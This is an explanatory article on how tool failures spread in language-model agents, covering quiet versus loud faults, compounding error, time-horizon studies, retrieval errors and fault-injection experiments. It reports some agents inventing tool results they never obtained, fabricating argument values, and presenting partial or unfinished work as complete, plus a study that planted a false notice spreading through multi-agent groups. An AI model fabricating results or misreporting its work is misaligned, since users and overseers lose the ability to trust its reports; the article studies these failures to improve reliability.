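# How Tool Failures Spread in Language Model Agents: Retrieval Errors, Code Execution and External Services

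## What is a tool-using agent, and how can a tool call fail?

A tool-using agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an operation for other software to carry out (a tool call), reads the result and chooses again until it stops. Its tools may include web search, database queries, a place to run code, an email account or a payment service. Without tools, a language model only produces text, so it can explain how to refund a customer but cannot look up the order or move the money. People use agents to write software, browse the web and serve customers.

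Engineers call the ordinary software around the model the *harness*. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the harness assembles the model's prompt, parses what the model writes, runs the loop and manages the growing conversation. A programmer sets the order of operations in a traditional program in advance, but in an agent the model's output determines the next operation, and that output depends on what earlier tools returned. A wrong tool result can therefore change everything the agent does afterwards.

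### The loop

"The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The model writes a request, and other code acts on it. One round goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes and their types.
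2. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that contains the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier for the call.
3. The harness parses the call, checks it and runs the tool. The check may be a comparison with the schema, a permission rule or a prompt that asks a person to approve.
4. The harness adds the tool result to the conversation, marked with the call's identifier, and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
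5. The model either writes another call, which starts the next round, or writes its final answer.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes nearly the same cycle. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers and can complete several rounds before returning anything to the application that sent the request. In those cases, Anthropic's software does part of the harness's work.

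The model receives only the tool's schema and the returned result, not the tool's code. Any evidence that a tool has failed must therefore be in the returned text, or in a conflict between that text and the rest of the conversation or the model's general knowledge.

A loop can also end before the job is finished. Anthropic attaches a stop reason to each response, and the possible reasons include a completed answer, a length limit and a refusal. A harness that treats every stop as a completed answer will report unfinished work as complete.

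### A refund in three calls

A customer of a hypothetical shop writes that one of the three mugs in order A-1047 arrived broken and asks for a refund on that mug. The shop's agent has one tool that looks up orders, one that computes refunds and one that pays them.

| Step | Tool call the model writes | Tool result the model then reads |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | `get_order(order_id="A-1047")` | `{"item": "mug", "quantity": 3, "total_paid": 48.60}` |
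| Compute the refund | `compute_refund(total_paid=48.60, quantity=3, returned=1)` | `{"refund": 16.20}` |
| Issue it | `issue_refund(order_id="A-1047", amount=16.20)` | `{"status": "issued", "refund_id": "R-552"}` |

The model then writes to the customer that $16.20 is on its way. The request, the three calls, their results and the closing message make up the *trajectory*, the full record of the task in order.

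The model carries numbers from one step to the next by copying them. It reads 48.60 in the first result and writes 48.60 into the second call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, relies on the same copying. In an example from its specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), one tool creates a shopping basket and returns an identifier, which the model must include in each later call.

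In a variant of this example, the customer had a 10% discount, but the order service reads a cached record from before the discount and returns a total of 54.00. The refund tool divides correctly and returns 18.00. That amount is ordinary for the order, so the payment service pays it. The shop has paid $1.80 too much, although two of the three tools worked correctly and the trajectory contains no error message.

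### Tools that fetch, transform and act

The three tools in the example are of different kinds, and a fault has different consequences in each. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls them source, processor and action tools. A source tool fetches information, as `get_order` does. A processor tool transforms information the agent already has, for example by computing a refund, converting a currency or translating a text. An action tool has a *side effect*, meaning that it changes something in the world, for example by sending an email, booking a flight or issuing a refund.

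When a source or processor tool goes wrong, the immediate damage is a wrong piece of text in the conversation. A later step can still contradict it, and the agent can easily repeat the lookup or discard the number. Once `issue_refund` has run, the money has left the account, and the shop must take another action to correct the mistake, such as asking the customer for $1.80 back. Some actions, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read, can't be reversed at all.

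This is why an error, wherever it began, matters most when it reaches a tool with side effects. The stale total would have been harmless in a task that ended with a summary for an employee to check. MCP's specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that the software ask for confirmation before sensitive operations.

Some tools fit all three kinds. A shell, which runs whatever command the model writes, can list files with one command, sort them with the next and delete them with a third. The kind therefore depends on the individual call, and a harness that approves all use of the shell has approved deletion as well as reading.

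### Loud and quiet, transient and permanent

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) calls a tool failure loud when the tool returns an explicit error and quiet when the result is well formed but wrong. Other papers call the two "explicit" and "implicit", or use the term "silent" failures. A quiet failure in Kraishan's sense keeps the type and shape of the correct result but changes its content, such as by altering a number, dropping an item from a list, or putting a different value in a field.

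Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) use a broader definition in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*. They call a failure silent when the call appears to succeed, the returned information is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task, and nothing alerts the agent or the user. In their example, a service holds 10,000 records but returns only the first 1,000, which the agent then presents as "the records". The answer is wrong even if every returned record is correct, so the broader definition is more useful for an agent that has to act on the answer.

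The other axis is persistence. A *transient* fault clears if the call is repeated, while a *permanent* one does not. Crossing the two axes gives four cells, a grid that Zhu and colleagues use in ToolMaze, their benchmark of recovery from tool failures. Here it is for the order lookup in the refund task:

| Fault | What `get_order` returns | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Loud, transient | "503 Service Temporarily Unavailable" | Wait a little and repeat the same call |
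| Loud, permanent | "410 Tool Permanently Removed" | Stop calling it; find the order by another route, or stop and report which step failed |
| Quiet, transient | The total from before the discount, read once from an old cache | Notice the conflict with the customer's receipt and repeat the lookup |
| Quiet, permanent | The total from before the discount, every time, because an update changed what the field means | Take the amount from an independent source such as the payment record; without one, issue nothing and report the conflict |

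For the loud failures in the table, the error message often gives a clue to how long the fault will last. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) distinguishes a soft rate limit, where a service rejects requests because the caller has sent too many, from a hard one, where the provider has suspended the account. Retrying after a pause can work for a soft limit but won't restore a suspended account.

Waiting and repeating a failed call is sound for a lookup, but much less so for a payment. Suppose `issue_refund` times out, meaning that no answer arrives within the allowed period. The payment service may already have sent the money, and the agent can't tell from the error message whether it did. Repeating the request is safe only if it is *idempotent*, meaning that carrying it out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once. Otherwise the agent should first look up whether the refund exists.

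The faults in the quiet rows are harder to handle because both responses start with noticing a problem, and nothing in the tool result prompts a check. Some quiet faults are obviously impossible, such as the negative stock count that Zhu and colleagues mention, but a total of 54.00 for three mugs is believable. MCP lets a tool declare a schema for its results and recommends that the receiving software validate results against it, but 54.00 passes because it is a number, as the schema requires.

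Repeating the lookup can also mislead the agent. If the cache was stale only once, a second lookup returns 48.60 and exposes the fault. But if the field now always holds the price before discount, the second lookup returns 54.00 again, which looks like confirmation. The agent can confirm the price only by checking a source that does not share the fault.

### Tool, model or harness

A tool is usually several layers of software. Singh and colleagues trace a chain from the agent through a wrapper (the code that presents a service to the agent) and an API (the service's interface for other programs) to the underlying database or program. The database may hold a wrong value, the API may leave out a field that the service's website shows, or the wrapper may drop a field that the API returned, but the model receives the same kind of text in each case.

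A tool call can also fail because the model's request is wrong, even when the tool works correctly. In the refund task, the model might call `cancel_order` instead of `issue_refund`, write A-1074 for A-1047, or enter the full 48.60 as the refund amount. Chen and colleagues also describe calls to tools that do not exist, and a case in which the model skipped the call. In that case, an agent built with the agent framework CrewAI returned text that looked like web search results, although its search tool had never run.

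Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows how similar a tool fault and a model mistake can look. It gives two sample results with the same error flag. In one, a weather service is unavailable (HTTP 500), and the agent can sensibly send the same call again. In the other, the call lacked the required location, so the same call will fail again and the model has to supply the location.

Schemas catch only some of these errors. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the model's calls conform to the schema, which rules out a missing argument or a word where a number belongs. But A-1074 and A-1047 both fit the schema for an order number, so strict mode doesn't prevent the model from swapping digits. If the application already knows which order the conversation concerns, OpenAI recommends leaving the order parameter out of the refund tool and having code fill in the number.

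Whether the model can correct a bad call depends on whether the error message reaches it. MCP reports errors in two ways. Service failures, invalid arguments and broken business rules come back as tool results with an error flag, and the specification recommends passing these to the model. Unknown tools and malformed requests produce protocol errors, which the receiving software may or may not pass on to the model. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a documentation page for programmers, describes a protocol error as one "the model never sees". An accepted amendment, Model Context Protocol's *input validation errors as tool execution errors*, moved invalid arguments into the first group so that the model could read the error message and try again. Whether a fault is loud or quiet therefore depends partly on the software between the model and the tool. If a harness discards an error message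 and returns an empty result, a loud fault becomes a quiet one.

The remaining place where a call can go wrong is the harness, the software between the model and the tool. It can lose, duplicate or garble something even when the model has written the right call and the tool works. For example, a model can write several calls in one reply, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will. A harness that handles only the first call, such as an order lookup, would silently drop the rest.

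Many defects arise with streaming, where the model's output arrives in pieces as it is generated. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) describes a case in which LangChain, another framework for building agents, failed to join the pieces of a tool call from the model Qwen3 when the later pieces lacked the call's name and identifier. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a streaming mismatch in the framework Agno that made it run tools redundantly. An extra run of `get_order` wastes a moment, but an extra run of `issue_refund` could pay the customer twice, even though the model called the tool only once.

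Garbled arguments are harder to notice. Chen and colleagues describe a case in Gemini-CLI, Google's command-line agent, where the model wrote a valid note to accompany a code change and put some words in backticks. The harness passed the note through a shell, which treats text in backticks as a command to run, and those words disappeared from the note. The model's output alone would not have revealed the problem, so one has to compare the call the model wrote with the call that ran, and the result the tool returned with the result that entered the conversation.

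Investigators of a real incident have to reconstruct all this afterwards, so researchers often cause the failure themselves at a point they choose and watch how the agent responds. This method is called *fault injection*, and Kraishan traces it to dependable computing, the engineering of systems that must keep working when parts fail. Gupta's injector wraps each tool and, with a set probability, replaces the true result with an error message or an altered result.

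## How does one wrong tool result spread through a task?

In the refund example with the stale record, one wrong total from the order service led to a wrong payment. This is called *propagation*, which happens when a later step uses a wrong result and carries the error beyond the call that produced it. In a longer task, errors can start at more points and affect more steps.

### The arithmetic of many steps

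The simplest model of a long task assumes that each step fails independently with the same probability p, and that a single failure ruins the task. It therefore leaves out the possibility that one error causes another. Under this model, the chance of finishing n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5% error rate per step, an agent finishes a 20-step task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

Repairing errors raises the chance of success considerably. With a 5% error rate per step, if the agent or its harness catches and repairs 60% of errors, only 2% of steps do lasting damage, and the chance of completing a 20-step task successfully is 0.98²⁰ = 0.67. The table gives the chance of success for tasks of other lengths at the same error rate.

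| Share of errors repaired | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 82% | 67% | 36% | 13% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% | 78% | 61% |

In this model, p is the rate of *new* errors. Counting every wrong result in a trajectory overestimates p, because the count includes steps that inherited an earlier error. Suppose 5% of all steps are wrong and each new error spoils the next four steps. Then only about 1% of steps introduce an error, and about 82% of 20-step tasks contain no errors (0.99²⁰). Using 5% for p would give 36% (0.95²⁰).

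The model can also overestimate the chance of success. If a wrong result makes further mistakes more likely, p rises during the task and the chance of success falls faster than the product. Researchers can look for such a change by comparing how often agents finish short and long tasks.

### Is the failure rate constant?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs agents on the same tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve of each agent's success rate against the time the tasks take a person. They call the task length at which the curve crosses 50% the agent's 50% time horizon, and they also found the length at which it crosses 80%.

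Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Success then falls exponentially with task length: an agent with a 50% horizon of h succeeds on tasks of length t with probability 2^(−t/h). Its 80% horizon is therefore ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times its 50% horizon. This ratio is the same for every constant rate, so it can be used to test the proposal. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should have an 80% horizon of 39 minutes.

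Kwa and colleagues measured a lower ratio of 80% to 50% horizons, between 0.17 and 0.25, for models released up to early 2025. At that ratio, the agent with the two-hour horizon would manage only 20 to 30 minutes at 80% reliability. The test is hard to repeat on the strongest recent models, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its set of tasks.

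One explanation is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, perhaps because an agent that gets through the early steps has understood the task. Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* how this view took hold. Hamilton fitted curves in which the risk changes as a power of elapsed task time, and the fits for leading models implied a falling risk. Hamilton's values correspond to horizon ratios of roughly 0.15 to 0.28, which covers METR's range. Ord then dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate and concluded that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on."

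But a low ratio can also arise when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR reports, for example, that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate of about one half at that length is therefore an average over a mixture of tasks, few of which it had an even chance of completing.

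Suppose each task has a constant failure rate, but half the tasks have a half-life of 7 hours and the other half have a half-life of 21 minutes. The combined success rate falls to 80% at 14 minutes and to 50% at 68 minutes. The ratio of these times is 0.21, which is within METR's range even though the risk never changes within any task.

Zhao proves that, in general, when the ratio on METR's type of curve is below one quarter, the curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. More data of the same kind can't show which of these is happening, because each task appears at only one length. Telling them apart requires giving an agent the same opening steps in both a short task and a long one.

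Zhao tested two open-weight reasoning models from different families on an artificial task whose steps a program can check one by one. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered average accuracy on the first steps, which the short and long versions shared. The longer lists in the prompt appeared to account for the largest part of the drop. Accumulated errors can't explain the drop, because the extra steps came after the shared ones. So the error rate per step depends on the length of the whole task even before anything has gone wrong, and a rate measured on short tasks will underestimate an agent's error rate on long ones.

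*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that the risk per step rises during a run, but its figures are hard to use. It projects 42% success over 8 steps from a mean reliability of 61% per step, but multiplying that reliability across all 8 steps gives about 2%.

Time horizons reflect every kind of failure, including a poor plan or a misread instruction, so they cannot isolate the effect of a wrong tool result.

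### A bound on accumulated error

The models so far treat a task as either ruined or intact. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, instead measure how far each response departs from the correct one, and ask how the departures add up over a chain of MCP tool calls. They give each response a distortion between 0 and 1:

Δ = (1 − λ)F + λE

F compares facts by dividing the weight of the facts shared by the response and the ideal answer by the weight of all facts in either, then subtracting the result from 1. E compares meaning by taking the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text), subtracting it from 1 and halving the result. λ sets how much F and E each count. The cumulative distortion D(T) is the sum of Δ over T tool calls.

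The analysis assumes that the effect of one response on another k steps later shrinks in proportion to βᵏ, where β is below 1. If one response can directly influence up to B later queries, the analysis also requires βB < 1.

A martingale is a random sequence whose expected next value equals its present value. Fan and colleagues build one from the running forecast of D(T), revised after each response. Their assumption limits how far a single response can move that forecast. The limit is 1 + C: 1 for the response's own distortion, and C = α/(1 − βB) for everything it influences afterwards, where α is a constant of at most 1. A standard result, Azuma's inequality, then limits how far the whole sequence can wander. With probability at least 1 − η, D(T) exceeds its expected value by no more than

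(1 + C) √(2T ln(1/η))

The expected total error grows at most in proportion to T, and deviations from it grow only as √T. Fan and colleagues conclude that errors in such a chain cannot grow exponentially.

That conclusion follows largely from the measure, because each Δ is at most 1, so T of them can never add up to more than T, with or without the theorem. A refund to the wrong customer and a badly garbled sentence both score the maximum of 1. The theorem adds a limit on deviations, but this limit is loose at practical lengths. With β = 0.7, B = 1 and α = 1, the 95% bound at 10 calls allows a deviation of about 33, although D(10) cannot exceed 10. If distortion averages 0.5 per call, the bound rules out no possible total until the chain passes roughly 450 calls.

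Fan and colleagues therefore used tighter, calibrated limits in their experiments. They tested three small, older models, Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with tools that always returned the same stored answer to the same query. After 10 calls, the average total distortion was 5.26, 4.92 and 5.33, against calibrated limits of about 9. After 60 calls, it was between 30 and 32. Distortion grew linearly, at about half a point per call, but it would also grow linearly if every response were equally distorted and no error spread.

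Fan and colleagues tested this more directly by corrupting tool outputs. Over 30 calls, Mistral-7B scored 15.89 with no corruption, 15.93 at a noise level of 0.1 and 15.96 at 0.2. They interpret the similar scores as robustness, but the scores could equally mean that the measure is barely sensitive to wrong tool results. Their code extracts facts as noun phrases of two or more words, so it might not count a total changed from 48.60 to 54.00 as a changed fact.

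The advice to "re-ground", or check against authoritative sources, about every 9 steps comes only from the assumption that an error's influence shrinks by a constant factor β at each step. The experimenters' standard setting was β = 0.7, which also set how strongly each query depended on earlier ones. At that setting, influence first falls below 5% at step 9, because 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04. The same rule recommends a check every 5 steps for β = 0.5 and every 29 for β = 0.9, so the agent checks less often when errors persist longer. This happens because the formula gives the time an error needs to fade by itself, which is a poor guide to when someone should look for it.

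The assumption fails when one error causes another. In the refund task, the model copies the stale total into the next call, where it has its full effect, and it would have the same effect if the model copied it fifty steps later. Branching makes this worse. If β is 0.7 and each result feeds two later calls, βB is 1.4. Keeping βB below 1 is sufficient but not necessary to limit the spread of errors, so errors may still stay limited at 1.4, but this is no longer guaranteed.

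Wrong results commonly persist in agents that save their work. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how systems store weakly supported intermediate results, pass them to tools and use them to justify later decisions. A warning that the original result was uncertain can get lost along the way. For example, a search tool may find only partial evidence, but the next component receives a fluent summary that doesn't mention the gap.

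### One wrong argument in the first call

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Bhaskar Gurram (2026) measured how errors spread by running the same task twice with the same model, once normally and once with a planted error. The tasks used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In the second run, software changed one argument in the agent's first tool call, after the model had written it, to a wrong value that still fitted the schema. It changed London to Manchester, moved a date by 180 days, or replaced one patient's identifier with another's. The tool then returned the correct result for the altered call, and the agent continued the task with that result.

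The agent never saw the substitution, so its only chance to notice was in the result. From its position this is a quiet fault, since the result answers a different question from the one it asked. (A non-existent calendar event, another of the substitutions, could produce a loud one.)

Gurram scored the runs with a program that had access to the correct tool results. It checked which tools had run, with which arguments, what had changed as a result, and whether the values in the final answer came from the correct results. Over 1,085 pairs of runs and seven models, the planted error raised the share of wrong outcomes from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 points (95% interval 18.4 to 25.5). Of the 516 tasks that agents had completed correctly in the normal run, 286 went wrong with the planted error. In the other direction, 47 tasks changed from wrong to right, which gives an idea of the ordinary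 variation between runs.

The overall figure understates the effect of a wrong argument that reaches a tool, because it includes many runs in which no tool call succeeded. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and every call passed validation, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%, or 44.7 points, and 186 of 277 otherwise correct tasks failed. Gurram treats this subset as descriptive because the planted error could affect which runs qualified.

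| Model | Wrong in the normal run | Wrong with the planted error | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 53.1% | 89.1% | +36.0 |
| o3-mini (35 pairs) | 22.9% | 57.1% | +34.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 42.3% | 75.4% | +33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7% | 62.3% | +32.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.7% | 58.3% | +24.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.9% | 69.7% | +2.9 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 94.9% | 95.4% | +0.6 |

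The last two rows reflect missing tool calls rather than robustness, since an error cannot spread through a call that never runs. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, and often invented a result instead. GPT-4o-mini ran none in 95, and in 79 it wrote at least one call that failed validation.

Gurram also examined how the agent failed in the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong. In 157, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument, and in 135 of those the final answer also contained values that the correct results did not support. The agent left the task incomplete in 48 cases and refused in 39. Some refusals may have been sensible, since an agent that can't get a reliable answer should stop, but the scoring counts them as errors. The remaining 42 cases involved invented results, wrong values in the answer or invalid calls.

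These numbers allow only a rough comparison with the compounding model, because Gurram planted one error at the very start of short tasks. When the altered call ran without an error, agents still got about a third of the otherwise correct tasks right. If agents repaired a third of their errors in a 20-step task with a 5% error rate, they would finish it 51% of the time, compared with 67% at a 60% repair rate.

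### Why model judges missed most of the effect

Developers often score agents by asking another language model whether the final answer is right. On the same 1,085 pairs, majority votes by three model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini) showed an increase of only 2.5 points. A simple word-matching rule scored the results higher with the planted error than without it.

| Scoring method | Change in error rate, all pairs | Change where the altered call ran cleanly |
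|---|---|---|
| Program that checks the whole run | +22.0 points | +44.7 points |
| Panel of three model judges | +2.5 | +9.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini as sole judge | +4.6 | +13.6 |
| Word matching | −3.2 | −9.6 |

The judges compared each answer with a stored reference, but the references did not contain the answers. A typical reference was "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which gave a judge no way to check whether 31 degrees was Mumbai's temperature, another city's or made up. The panel also marked 67.2% of answers wrong in the normal runs, so few could change from right to wrong. Word matching failed because an answer about the wrong city still shares words with the reference.

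People did no better with the same material. Three annotators agreed closely with each other, but their majority verdict differed from the program's in 18 of 85 cases. Gurram checked those 18 against the correct tool results and found that the program was right in 16 and the annotators in none; two were ambiguous. The experiment shows that a judge needs the correct tool results, or some other way to establish the right answer, not that model judges are useless.

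The size of the main effect depends on an unusual harness. The prompt listed the tools without their argument schemas, so models had to guess argument names. If a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the call. When Gurram showed GPT-4o-mini the schemas, its accuracy in normal runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The seven models are also well behind the leading ones of late 2026, and Gurram planted errors only in the first call. The finding most likely to carry over is that schema validation does not protect against such errors. A simple runtime monitor Gurram tried did no better, and fired about as often without the planted error as with it.

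### Where wrong arguments come from

Gurram put the wrong arguments in on purpose. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, studied how models come to write them. They read through trajectories of ToolLLaMA, a model trained for tool use, and sorted the faulty arguments into five kinds:

- **Missing information:** the call leaves out something the task needs.
- **Redundant information:** the call adds a restriction the user never asked for, such as a limit on the number of results.
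- **Hallucinated name:** the call uses an argument that the tool does not have.
- **Task deviation:** the value is valid but wrong for the task, such as the region "US" in a request about Australia.
- **Specification mismatch:** the value has the wrong type or format, such as "Australia" where the tool expects an abbreviation.

An invented argument name or a missing required argument usually causes an explicit error. Redundant information and task deviation are more likely to go unnoticed. For instance, if an agent adds an unrequested limit of ten results, the tool returns a valid but short list, which the agent may treat as complete in a later step.

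A model can take the arguments for a tool call from the user's request, the tool's documentation or an earlier tool result. Xiong and colleagues altered each of these in turn, using 15 kinds of change on 600 trajectories per model, and compared the new arguments with those in the original, correct run. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, ToolLLaMA-v2 and Qwen2.5-Plus.

Missing details in the user's request did the most harm. When Xiong and colleagues deleted the first or last detail the tool needed, the models supplied a value that deviated from the task in 42% to 59% of cases. They tended to make up a plausible value and continue. Wrong data types in the documentation were the main cause of badly formatted values, at 21% to 24%.

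Changes to earlier tool results had smaller effects. When Xiong and colleagues renamed fields, added a prefix to identifiers or broke the JSON format, task deviation stayed between about 1% and 20%, depending mostly on the model. GPT-3.5-Turbo deviated in 18% to 20% of cases under all five changes, from a harmless switch of naming style to broken formatting, which suggests that much of its deviation was ordinary variation between runs. None of these changes replaced a correct fact with a false one, so the low rates aren't evidence that models resist wrong data.

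Xiong and colleagues also found that more than half of the failed cases contained more than one kind of fault. Every kind except the hallucinated name tended to occur with task deviation, and the link was strongest for redundant information. A plausible explanation is that a needless filter narrows what the tool returns, and the model then reasons from the narrowed result, but the data do not show which fault came first.

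Sometimes the chain repaired itself. When a detail was missing and another tool could supply it, the models sometimes called that tool first.

### From one agent to the next

Some systems divide a task among several agents that read each other's messages. One agent's wrong conclusion then enters the next agent's conversation much as a tool result would. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents may reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently, and that agents built on similar models can share weaknesses.

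In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a plausible but outdated notice about a moved data source in the instructions of the first agent in a group. They counted how many agents repeated the notice or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks they tried, every agent eventually adopted it, even in some groups with an agent assigned to review the work.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In groups built with the framework LangGraph, where a supervisor assigns tasks to worker agents, an error planted in the supervisor reached all of them. An error planted in a worker reached 9.7%, because it could spread only if the supervisor adopted it.

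Repeated exposure helps explain the high rates. Xie and colleagues model each message from a misled agent as a separate chance to mislead the recipient. In groups where all agents talk to each other, they estimate that chance at 37%. An agent that hears the same false claim from three others would adopt it with probability 1 − 0.63³, or 75%. The planted notice was also part of an agent's instructions, which carry more authority than a tool result, so ordinary tool errors may spread less readily.

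Chains of agents can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct revise each other's answers to factual questions. Over three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, although accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. The questions covered general knowledge. A model can compare a claim about photosynthesis with what it learned in training, but it can't check what a customer paid for order A-1047 that way.

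## What happens when the agent retrieves wrong, outdated or missing information?

An agent uses *retrieval* to look up facts it can't determine from its training. Software searches documents, records or web pages and adds the text it finds to the model's conversation. A search that returns the wrong page still counts as a successful call, so most retrieval errors don't produce an error message.

### From query to answer

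Suppose the shop in the refund example keeps its rules on a few hundred help pages. One page allows returns within 60 days, but two paragraphs later it limits sale items to exchanges. A customer asks for a refund on a mug bought in a sale 40 days ago. The shop owes only an exchange, but the agent can get this wrong at any of five steps.

Before any query arrives, software usually cuts the pages into short passages and stores each one separately. If the cut falls between the shop's 60-day refund rule and its exception, a search can return the rule alone. The agent then pays a refund the shop doesn't owe, even though everything it read was accurate.

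The agent may then search for "broken mug refund" when the page says "reduced goods", or it may not search at all. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on *ComplexMCP*, a benchmark built on simulated apps, and found that they often assume nothing is left over from earlier use. The models added items to a shopping cart and checked out without looking at what was already in it, so they also bought items from an earlier session.

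The search tool compares the query with an index, a prepared copy of the collection, using either words or embeddings. The index is only as current as its last update, so it may hold last year's version of a policy, this year's or both.

The tool then ranks the matches and returns the top few, so a tool that returns ten passages drops the eleventh. An old page can also outrank its replacement because its wording is closer to the query.

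Finally, the model reads the passages. If the search returns nothing, the model can easily conclude that no rule exists, when the query may have been badly worded or the index incomplete. If two passages conflict, the model has to work out which one is in force, but a passage cut from its page may have lost its date.

A search that returns only part of the needed information is harder to spot than one that returns nothing. Xia and colleagues describe an assistant that must decide whether an employee can approve a laptop purchase for a contractor. The search returns passages about employee spending limits that hardly mention contractors. In their design, the system records the poor coverage and uses it to decide whether to search again before the model drafts an answer.

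### What a missing policy costs

The numbers in this example are invented. The shop's agent handles 10,000 requests. For 10% of them, the search results don't include the right policy, and in 60% of those cases the agent acts anyway instead of handing the request to an employee. If every such action is wrong, the agent takes 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 600 wrong actions.

| Change | Policy missing | Agent acts anyway | Wrong actions | Requests handed to staff |
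|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% | 600 | 400 |
| Agent abstains more | 10% | 30% | 300 | 700 |
| Search improves | 5% | 60% | 300 | 200 |
| Both | 5% | 30% | 150 | 350 |

Halving either rate halves the wrong actions, but the staff have less work if the search improves and more if the agent abstains more often. The table also assumes that the agent never abstains when it has the right policy. If a more cautious agent hands over 5% of the 9,000 requests for which it found the policy, the staff receive another 450, for a total of 1,150.

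The two rates are unlikely to be independent. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared how often models declined to answer questions with and without retrieved documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of the time without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of that drop is welcome, since the documents often contain the answer. But when they didn't, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained. A search upgrade that replaces empty results with loosely related pages could therefore raise the 60%.

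When the documents didn't contain enough information, the models in that study still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, partly from memory and partly because some questions, such as yes-or-no ones, are easy to guess.

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency with 93% accuracy on 115 examples labelled by people. They combined a sufficiency label with the answering model's own confidence estimate, and had the system abstain when the combined score fell below a threshold. Among the questions the system answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2% to 10%. An operator could set a higher threshold for payments than for general questions.

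However, the definition of sufficient context doesn't require the information to be true. Last year's returns policy is sufficient context for a question about returns, so a check for sufficient context can catch a missing document but not an outdated one.

### Finding the rule and applying it

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated customer service at a bank, shows how much search contributes to agents' failures. Agents were given 698 documents on products and internal procedures and 97 tasks, which required an average of 18.6 documents each. A program checked whether the bank's database ended in the right state, so a friendly reply could not make up for a wrong action. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it. An agent that misses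 those rules will freeze the card as asked and fail the task.

GPT-5.2 did best, completing 25.5% of tasks when it searched the documents with shell commands. Agents with no access to the documents completed about 2%. When Shi and colleagues put exactly the required documents into the conversation, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 39.7% of tasks, up from 24.7% when it had to search for itself, but it still failed most of them. Putting the whole collection into the prompt worked worse than searching, with a best score of about 12%.

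The model also affects which documents a search finds. With the same search tool, Claude Opus 4.5 retrieved 57% of the required documents, while GPT-5.2 without reasoning retrieved only 28%. Shi and colleagues attribute about 23% of failures to inefficient searching and unwarranted assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents looked only at credit cards.

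Newer models have roughly doubled the top score on these banking tasks. Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* ranking with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Differences in set-up may account for part of the gain.

### When the retrieved text is false

The documents in the bank tasks were correct. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested agents with false information. They gave 14 models 418 factual questions and a live web search, and had another model rewrite the search results to replace the right answer with a false one that fitted the surrounding text.

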